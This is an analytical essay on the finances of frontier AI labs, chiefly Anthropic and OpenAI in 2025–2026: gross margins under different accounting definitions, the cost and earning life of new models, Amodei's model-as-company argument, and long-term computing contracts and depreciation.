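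Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps $20 and serving the requests costs $15. Anthropic has $65 left however it reports the sale. Its current method gives revenue of $100 and a gross margin of 85%. If it counted only the $80 it received as revenue, the margin would be 81%. If it reported revenue of $100 but counted Amazon's $20 as a cost of revenue, the margin would be 65%.

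According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the company does not disclose how much it pays each partner. If partners received 20% of these sales, they would get about $1.6 billion, and counting that as a cost of revenue would reduce Anthropic's overall gross margin from 85% to 76%. At 30%, the margin would be 71%.

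#### Staff and safeguards

The pay of an engineer who keeps the service running could count as cost of revenue, while the pay of one who designs the next model counts as research and development. Many engineers do both, so a lab has to divide their pay between the two categories. The amounts could be large at OpenAI, where research and development cost $8.6 billion in 2025, excluding the payments to Microsoft. That sum would include researchers' pay and any research computing bought from other suppliers.

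None of the four lines is specifically for safety work. A filter that scans every request is part of delivering the service, so the computing it uses would normally count as a cost of revenue. Designing the filter and evaluating models before release fit better under research and development. A lab that shifted some spending from pre-release testing to filtering could therefore report a lower gross margin even if it spent no more on safety overall.

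Gross margin is also a poor measure of how much more a lab can spend on safety. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter, its best of the year so far, was only about 8 cents per dollar of revenue. A new safety program costing one cent per dollar would have used up about an eighth of that profit, but it would hardly affect an 85% gross margin.

Some safety costs appear in the accounts only as lower revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. This was about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss for the period. Blocking all of these customers earlier would have cost Anthropic less than the revenue they brought in if it could have sold the capacity to others.

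### Margins under stricter definitions

A strict definition of gross margin would count all computing, including training, as a cost of revenue. By this definition, Anthropic's gross margin was 45% in the first half of 2026 and 42% in the third quarter. OpenAI's 2025 margin falls even more, from 43% to −38%, if its $10.59 billion of research payments to Microsoft is moved into cost of revenue. Zitron believes these payments were mostly for training.

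This is too strict a measure of what it costs to serve customers, but it is useful for judging a company that must keep training new models to retain its customers.

The next table shows Anthropic's first half under several definitions. The last column shows what the figures would have been if Anthropic had charged 30% less but sold the same number of tokens and spent the same amount on computing. The rows with cloud partners are calculated on the assumption that the partners keep 20% of what they sell.

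| What counts as cost of revenue | Gross margin | Gross margin with prices 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cost of revenue | 85% | 79% |
| Reported cost plus cloud partners' share | 76% | 69% |
| All computing | 45% | 22% |
| All computing plus cloud partners' share | 35% | 12% |

A 30% price cut would barely have affected the reported margin, but it would have increased Anthropic's operating loss from $693 million to more than $5 billion.

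### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that Anthropic's high margin comes from its accounting choices. Its cost of revenue rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose about 14-fold. Total computing costs nearly quadrupled, from about $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion. Cost of revenue therefore fell from at most 44% of computing costs to at most 27%, even as customers used far more of the service. Anthropic may have become much more efficient at serving customers, expanded its research even faster than its service, or classified more of its costs as research.

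Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not report how many tokens it processed for customers, what it earned and spent per token, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. By comparison, they note, American oil and gas producers must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average cost of production. With similar figures for tokens, investors could see whether Anthropic's serving costs had really fallen.

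But accounting choices cannot explain all of the improvement. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents the gross margin as an answer to the doubters, but the fall in total computing costs per dollar of revenue is better evidence, because moving costs between serving and research does not affect it.

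A second argument is that the margins are temporary. The chip shortage of 2026 made it hard for rivals to add capacity and compete on price. An article in Fortune (2026) on AI companies' share offerings estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing prices down by 30 to 50% a year and limiting the margins any lab can maintain. Anthropic's prices have started to fall. Lower prices on new models and discounts on contracts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue.

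Scarcity raised Anthropic's costs as well as its prices. A company that must spend $5.0 billion on short-term computing in a single quarter would benefit from cheaper chips. Anthropic told investors that its dedicated infrastructure will let it replace this computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Lower prices can also increase demand, because customers start using AI agents for tasks that were previously too expensive.

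If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could end its short-notice rentals fairly quickly, but it would still owe what it had promised under older contracts. Kahn notes that many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The second quarter was probably unusually favourable, because demand surged when much of the capacity was already under contract. The third quarter was unusually expensive, so neither is a safe guide to what Anthropic will earn in a normal year.

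### Why Anthropic and OpenAI look so different

Both companies sell chatbots, coding agents and access to models by the token. Much of the gap between them in the first table comes from comparing different years. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, or about $1.80 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.60 per dollar of revenue over all of 2025. The 135% rise in Anthropic's cost of revenue also implies that its gross margin was about 12% in early 2025, compared with OpenAI's 43% for the year.

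Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research in six months, an annual rate of $19.4 billion. OpenAI spent almost exactly that much in 2025, so Anthropic did not become profitable by spending less on research. It had much more revenue to cover the spending. OpenAI's margins may also have improved in 2026, so the 2025 figures can't show how far apart the companies are now.

The labs' customers differ in ways that affect margins. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they accounted for 74% of its revenue in that time. Most of these customers pay by usage, so heavy use increases Anthropic's revenue along with its costs.

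OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and cheap Go plan. Free users cost money to serve but bring in little or no revenue unless they see ads or later subscribe.

Subscriptions are riskier than usage-based sales because the price is fixed however much the customer uses. Anthropic's Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and its Opus 5.5 model costs $20 per million output tokens for customers who pay by usage. If Anthropic spent $3 to produce a million output tokens, a customer who used 10 million would cost $30 to serve, ignoring input. That customer would pay $200 under usage-based pricing but only $20 with a subscription. Usage limits reduce this risk, and subscribers who hardly use the service are very profitable.

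Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on price. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, two and a half times its price for Opus 5.5. Businesses may pay this for difficult work where a better answer saves an expensive employee's time. Sacra says OpenAI is cutting prices aggressively to win over developers. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's newly public margins to judge how far it can undercut Anthropic's prices. If he is right, part of the gap between the two companies' margins could close because Anthropic's fall rather than because OpenAI's rise.

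## What a new model costs and how long it earns

Research and development is the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money on operations. This spending would resemble a software company's investment in a program if customers paid for a new model for ten years, but if they move to something better after four months, the lab has to spend the money again.

### What the money pays for

A lab starts spending on a model long before the training run that produces it. Researchers train small models to compare ideas before they risk a large budget on one of them. Some runs fail, and others produce models that the lab never releases. The final run, which produces the model customers use, starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to imitate enormous amounts of text. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens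 whatever led to good results.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated how OpenAI divided its research and development spending in 2025:

| | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $8.3 billion | 56% |
| Staff, including shares | $4.6 billion | 31% |
| Data, including human experts and practice tasks for reinforcement learning | $1 billion | 7% |
| Networking and other computing costs | $0.6 billion | 4% |
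| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion | 3% |

The final training run is a small part of a lab's research computing. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, excluding the trial runs before them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this estimate with figures from two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which disclosed their research computing costs when they went public.

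| | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu had to estimate what the Chinese labs' final runs cost. They started from the number of arithmetic operations each run needed:

> cost of a run = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

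Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a run needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, which can do 989 trillion a second. At 25% utilisation, it takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 an hour, while at 10% it costs $16.9 million. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, tends to have low utilisation because the model spends much of the time generating text, so it costs more per operation than pre-training.

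The inputs are uncertain, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and chip prices. MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run cost came from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research computing behind those models.

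The figure for OpenAI depends on press reports of its spending but is plausible. According to the audited accounts that Zitron obtained, OpenAI spent a total of $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, which leaves $2.8 billion for staff, data and everything else besides computing. If final runs took the same share of research computing in 2025, they cost about $800 million, or less than 6% of the estimated research and development budget.

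The high cost of experiments helps competitors, because a lab that already knows which ideas work can skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train on a leading model's answers, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent a larger share of its computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as you would expect if followers need fewer experiments. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

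### How fast the cost is growing

OpenAI used to increase training computation about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI. That pattern ended with GPT-5, which used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Training costs probably grew more slowly than computation, because chips became cheaper over the same years.

Recent spending has grown more slowly than that. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's research computing costs rose about 2.3-fold between 2024 and 2025. Its audited research and development expense rose about 2.5-fold. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total computing budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, though this includes the cost of serving customers. Costs that grow 2.3-fold a year take almost three years to rise tenfold, compared with about two years at threefold growth.

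### Each model as a company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that fast growth in training costs makes labs look less profitable than they are. In August 2025, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he suggested treating each model as a separate company that pays for its own training and keeps its own revenue. A model succeeds on this view if

> revenue over its life − cost of serving it > cost of creating it

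The lab itself has to pay for the next model while it sells the current one. If each model sells for one year, and we ignore marketing and other overheads, the lab makes a profit in that year only if

> revenue from the current model − cost of serving it > cost of creating the next model

Let *m* be the current model's revenue minus its serving cost, divided by what it cost to create. Let *g* be the cost of the next model divided by the cost of the current one. The model is profitable when *m* is more than 1, but the lab is profitable only when *m* is more than *g*. Every model can therefore make money while the lab loses money every year, as long as

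> 1 < *m* < *g*

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice its cost and the next one costs ten times as much, so *m* is 2 and *g* is 10. He ignores serving costs for simplicity. His example covers the first three years in the table, and the last two rows extend it.

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of the next model | Lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
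| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if costs level off | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2026, if costs rise tenfold again | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |

The three models make profits of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. But the last model costs so much more than the others that it determines whether the three make money overall. If it brought in less than $8.9 billion, it would lose more than the $1.1 billion the first two earned. Profits on earlier models are therefore weak evidence that the next, much larger investment is safe.

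Amodei expects the growth to end in one of two ways. Models may reach a size that labs cannot exceed, after which the business becomes very profitable, or they may stop improving, leaving a lab with one large investment that never pays off. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, objects that Amodei's argument assumes customers will keep paying enough for each improvement to double the lab's money, and that a free alternative released six months later could cut the earning period short.

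The tenfold yearly increase also exaggerates the problem. If costs grow 2.3-fold a year and each model earns twice its cost, the lab comes close to breaking even. A large loss at that growth rate suggests that the models earn too little or that overheads are too high.

### Dividing chips between training and serving

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained profit differently. A lab orders computing capacity a year or two ahead, before it knows what demand will be. Demand then determines how much of that capacity goes to serving customers, and research gets the rest.

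His illustration is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half for serving, which brings in $150 billion, and half for training. Ignoring other costs, it makes a profit of $50 billion. The general formula is

> profit = computing budget × (share used for serving × revenue per dollar of serving − 1)

Here each dollar of serving brings in $3, so the lab breaks even when customers use a third of its chips.

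| Share used for serving | Revenue | Left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 60% | $180 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

A lab that underestimates demand makes more money but has less computing power for research. Safety research that needs many chips could therefore run short of them, even in the lab's most profitable years.

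Amodei thinks labs will settle on using about half their computing for research because research has diminishing returns. Raising that share from 50% to 70% gives a lab 1.4 times as much research computing. If each tenfold increase produces an equal step in ability, a 1.4-fold increase produces only about 15% of a step. Dwarkesh Patel replied that if progress is as fast and valuable as Amodei expects, a lab should put more than half into research and give up the profit.

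In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of computing costs fell outside cost of revenue, so the split was not even. Anthropic still came close to breaking even because it earned almost $7 for each dollar of cost of revenue, compared with $3 in Amodei's illustration.

### Did GPT-5 repay its cost?

Sevilla and colleagues tested the model-as-company argument on GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish revenue for each model, so they counted all the company's revenue, including from older models such as GPT-4o, while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

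They estimated revenue for the period at about $6 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent about $8.8 billion on serving over the whole year, and they assigned part of this to the GPT-5 period in proportion to revenue. Serving came to about $4 billion, 40 to 50% of it for free users. In March 2026, they revised their analysis, raising the serving cost and leaving a gross margin of about 30%, with a likely range of 25 to 45%.

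The gross profit was therefore about $2 billion. Marketing, administration and the staff who ran the service used up almost all of it, even before Microsoft took its reported 20% of revenue.

The cost of creating GPT-5 is harder to define, because research for one model often helps with others. Sevilla and colleagues counted research and development spending from the release of o3, OpenAI's previous major model, in April to that of GPT-5 in August. This came to about $5 billion, so GPT-5 earned back only about 40% of its cost and *m* was 0.4. At the same rate of gross profit, it would have needed more than ten months to cover that cost, but OpenAI replaced it after four.

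They also tried a longer period that included the successor, GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, gross profit had reached about $4 billion, but research spending had risen to more than $7 billion. OpenAI might still have broken even with several more months of sales and no further research spending.

The audited accounts, published in June, provide a check on these estimates. The last three rows of the table's audited column are based on OpenAI's full-year gross margin, applied to the $6 billion of revenue, and on Sevilla and colleagues' assumption that 35% of the year's research spending fell in the months before GPT-5.

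| OpenAI, 2025 | Sevilla and colleagues | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $13.1 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Serving cost or cost of revenue for the year | $8.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development for the year | about $15 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Gross profit while GPT-5 led | $2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Research before GPT-5 | $5 billion | $6.7 billion |
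| Share of research cost repaid | 40% | 39% |

OpenAI earned more on its sales than the estimate implied but also spent more on research, so the two errors nearly cancel. Part of the extra research spending went to computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for research and development, while the estimate for all research computing was $8.9 billion.

Anthropic's results in 2026 were much better than GPT-5's. In the first half of the year, it made $13.9 billion in gross profit and spent $9.7 billion on research and development. Most of the research behind the models it was selling took place earlier, when its budget was probably smaller, so those models very likely repaid their research costs out of gross profit, which GPT-5 did not. Counting an assumed 20% share for cloud partners as a cost would reduce the gross profit to $12.3 billion, still more than Anthropic spent on research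 and development.

Amodei's argument therefore probably held for Anthropic in early 2026 but not for OpenAI in late 2025. It depends on how much customers pay and for how long, which can differ between labs.

### What ends a model's earning life

A lab often makes its own model obsolete by releasing a better one. Many customers switch to the successor and some of the research carries over, which reduces the loss. GPT-5's research, for example, may help to produce GPT-6. A model therefore looks like a worse investment when judged by its months in the lead than when judged as part of a series.

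When customers leave for a rival's model, the lab loses their revenue altogether. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months, and OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.2 as an emergency response to competition.

Amodei doubts that such rivalry will eliminate profits. He told Dwarkesh Patel that models differ more than cloud services do, and that the cost of entry will leave only three or four serious competitors. He cited the Cournot model, in which each firm knows that selling more will lower the market price, so a small number of firms will stop expanding while the price is still above their costs. Patel pointed out that research ideas spread unusually fast between AI labs, which could make the differences among models short-lived.

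Open-weight models are a third source of pressure, since the companies that run them do not have to pay for their training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag on a common index of benchmark scores by finding, for each open model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

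Several earlier open models were also about two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The gap is wider in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for cybersecurity matched closed models from more than six months earlier.

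A model can still be valuable after a competitor matches it on a benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. But they judge newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours, while closed models still have an advantage on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. A lab may therefore keep its pricing power longer on the hardest jobs than on routine work.

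A few extra months in the lead can determine whether a model earns back its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion and brings in $200 million of gross profit a month while it leads. With a six-month lead, it repays its cost and earns another $200 million. With a three-month lead, it has earned only $600 million when competitors catch up. If its monthly gross profit then halves, the model takes four more months to break even. If gross profit instead falls by 90%, breaking even takes another 20 months, and the lab will probably have replaced the model by then.

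### A one-off cost or a recurring one?

A finished model does not wear out. If customers were satisfied with a fixed level of ability and no rival could offer it more cheaply, a lab could train one model and sell it for years, as software companies do.

Frontier labs are not in that position. Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that a lab that stopped training would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Two months is a guess, but Amodei agreed that training the next model is a large part of being a frontier lab. He had said earlier that a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and lose demand. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion from the labs' short lead over open models, although it notes that labs could also compete on services such as better integrations. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents as making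 a stronger claim, that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

The yearly cost of research depends heavily on how long the resulting model earns money. The $5 billion of research before GPT-5 would cost $1 billion a year if spread over five years, but about $14 billion a year if spread over the four months in which GPT-5 led. Four months is too short, since some of the knowledge lasted longer, but five years would be hard to defend when open models catch up within months.

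Most of a frontier lab's training spending in 2026 is best treated as a recurring cost of staying in business. Spending beyond what the lab needs to keep its current customers, such as on a much larger model meant to open new markets, is an investment that the lab could cut without losing its existing revenue. The accounts do not separate the two, and rivals' progress can make optional spending necessary.

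### The comparison with drug development

On *Cheeky Pint*, Amodei compared a lab to a drug company that develops one drug, uses its success to pay for ten more, and then develops a hundred. He immediately added that the numbers in the drug business don't really work that way. The two kinds of company are alike in their costs, since both spend heavily before they can sell anything, pay for many failures, and can judge each product by whether it earns back what it cost to develop.

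Their revenues are much less alike. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, although trials use up part of that time. GPT-5 led OpenAI's products for four months. When John Collison, the podcast's host, asked how a lab could protect its lead without patents, Amodei replied that rivals soon discover simple ideas for themselves, but that the engineering skill needed to build a complex model is harder to copy. That may slow competitors, but the open-weight figures suggest a delay of months.

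A pill is also usually cheap to make, while every answer from a model takes time on chips that could otherwise be training its successor. A drug company with a successful patented product can stop developing new drugs and collect revenue for years. If a frontier lab stopped developing new models, other companies could soon offer something as good as its latest one for less.

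## Computing capacity contracted years ahead

Labs have to order computing capacity before they know how much customers will buy. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that if Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, its revenue may not cover the bill, according to EconoTimes. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects demand to be higher about nine times out of ten.

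A lab that plans this way will run short more often than it has chips to spare. Anthropic ran short in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* reports that OpenAI also had to buy expensive computing at the last minute in 2025, because demand was higher than it expected. Ordering too much would take longer to show up, because much of the capacity labs have ordered does not exist yet.

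### Who pays for idle chips

The simplest way to get computing is to rent it on demand and stop paying when the work is done. Most large cloud contracts, however, are take-or-pay, which means the lab owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts often include a true-up payment for the shortfall. If the minimum is $10 billion and the lab uses only $7 billion of computing, it pays the other $3 billion.

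Under an equipment lease, the lab controls particular chips for a fixed term while another company owns them. The lab may have to find a building and power separately. It can also buy chips outright.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the chips at the start | Who loses if the chips stand idle | Who owns the chips when they are old |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
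| Take-or-pay cloud contract | Cloud company | Lab, up to the minimum | Cloud company |
| Equipment lease | Leasing company and its lenders | Lab, until the lease ends | Usually the leasing company |
| Lab's own chips | Lab | Lab | Lab |

The third column applies only if the lab can pay. If the lab goes bankrupt, the cloud or leasing company loses its customer and is left with idle chips.

Anthropic has take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the terms as of November 2, 2026:

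| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic can end any of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but weak demand does not entitle it to end a contract.

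Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX was much looser when the companies signed it in May 2026. It could bring SpaceX up to $45 billion by May 2029, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic was therefore firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any moment, and it accepted the risk that SpaceX would take the chips back. In October, Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft totalled at least $389.9 billion, according to Kahn. That was about $120 billion more than the minimums for the other three at the time, so the companies have probably enlarged the SpaceX deal since May.

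Anthropic is also starting to buy equipment. Chips and other gear make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and Tully reports that Anthropic will now sometimes pay for them and install them in buildings that other companies operate. These purchases had barely begun by mid-2026. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year was $482 million, or 3% of its revenue.

### Why Anthropic's totals differ

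Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6 | Up to $517 billion | Deals announced over eleven months, added up by The Information | Parekh |
| October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases | Kahn |
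| October 26 | $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases | Tully |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | Rijo |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |
| November 14 | $671.5 billion | Computing contracts, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |

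Some of the growth was real. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two filings. In late 2025, Anthropic had told investors that it would spend only $180 billion renting servers through 2029.

About half of the $900.9 billion, or $451.2 billion, is for leases Anthropic had signed that had not started by September 30. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

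By Tully's figure, Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. That is 49% of the November 2 total of $900.9 billion. Only $213.8 billion of that total came with usable termination rights or with conditions still to meet, such as a supplier finding finance. About $246 billion is in neither group, so Anthropic would struggle to escape roughly half to three-quarters of the total.

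The payments also vary a great deal over time. This table divides the $900.9 billion by when it falls due:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, which would not cover even the payments in the first row. The company needs to grow to pay its suppliers, and it has told investors so. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these give it time to grow, since they would cover three years of payments at the first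 rate, though less than two at the second.

### Customers who have promised much less

Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments, since most pay by usage and many can leave at short notice. According to Kahn, as of June 2026 they had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is about 15% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year from October 2026.

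So far, customers have chosen to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But spending that grows this fast without a contract could also shrink quickly. Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with minimum payments they cannot cancel. In exchange for the discount, customers take on some of the risk of idle chips.

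### OpenAI and its suppliers

OpenAI's balance sheet looks like that of a small software company. At the end of March 2026 it had no debt, and its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, according to Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). The balance sheet does not count OpenAI's computing contracts as debt. Dina puts the company's purchase commitments at about $665 billion, but Parekh describes the same figure as a forecast of computing spending through 2030, which OpenAI later raised to about $750 billion.

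The largest estimate comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the presentation projects about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion in February, but Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same spending. The July projection averages $171 billion a year, almost five times OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of roughly $36 billion, though OpenAI expects revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030.

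AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts as of November 2026, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total includes upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. No public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of it, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a non-cancellable share to compare with Anthropic's.

When a customer has promised to pay this much more than it earns, its suppliers carry much of the risk. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future sales at the end of August 2026, almost ten times its yearly revenue. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of that, and Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI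 contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026).

The chip company Nvidia has also taken on some of the risk by agreeing to guarantee part of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Patrizio reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) that Nvidia reduced its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The final deal backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts on a planned 8-gigawatt site, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (2026).

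Smaller suppliers are even more exposed. The British cloud company Nscale had revenue of $33 million in 2025, but by the end of August 2026 it had $103.4 billion of take-or-pay contracts, including up to $44.6 billion from Anthropic. Only $2.6 billion of the total was active. If Nscale can't raise the money to build, Anthropic may not have to pay, but it won't have the chips either. It would have to look for replacements at short notice, when computing is most expensive.

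### Two labs that lose a fifth of their sales

An invented example shows how commitments affect profit. Two labs each have revenue of $10 billion a year. Each spends $6 billion on computing to serve customers and $3 billion on staff and other fixed costs, leaving a profit of $1 billion. They differ only in how much of the computing they have committed to buy. Then each loses a fifth of its customers.

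| | Mostly committed | Mostly variable |
|---|---|---|
| Committed computing | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Variable computing | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Other fixed costs | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Profit before the loss of sales | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Operating leverage | 9 | 5 |
| Revenue afterwards | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Variable computing afterwards | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |
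| Profit or loss afterwards | −$0.8 billion | $0 |

If sales grow by a fifth instead, and the first lab's contracts give it enough spare capacity, its profit rises to $2.8 billion, while the second lab's rises to $2 billion.

Variable computing costs help a lab when customers leave but not when prices fall. Suppose both labs keep all their customers but have to cut prices by 20%. Each lab's revenue drops to $8 billion, its computing costs stay the same, and it loses $1 billion.

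The example also leaves out the higher price of flexible computing. Suppose a lab can get the same chips for $100 under a long contract or $125 at short notice. If it rents at short notice and needs a fifth less, it pays $100, the same as under the long contract, so it saves money only if demand falls further. Sarı's median prices for Nvidia's B300 in November 2026 were $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved. At those prices, demand would have to fall by more than 46% for flexibility to save money.

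Long contracts therefore make sense while chips are scarce, even for a lab that is unsure of its sales. If chips became plentiful, the on-demand price could fall below the contract price, and a lab with long contracts would pay more than rivals that buy on demand.

Anthropic falls between the two invented labs, because about half of its computing costs in the third quarter were short-term. As it replaces that computing with cheaper long-term capacity, its profit will become more sensitive to lost sales.

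### How long chips stay useful

When a company buys chips, it spreads their price over the years it expects to use them, as a yearly expense called depreciation. If the chips cost $60 billion, depreciation is $10 billion a year over six years, $15 billion over four and $20 billion over three. The company has spent the same cash in each case, but its reported profit can differ by $10 billion a year.

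The biggest buyers have disagreed about how long servers last. In early 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the large cloud companies were assuming much too long a life. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

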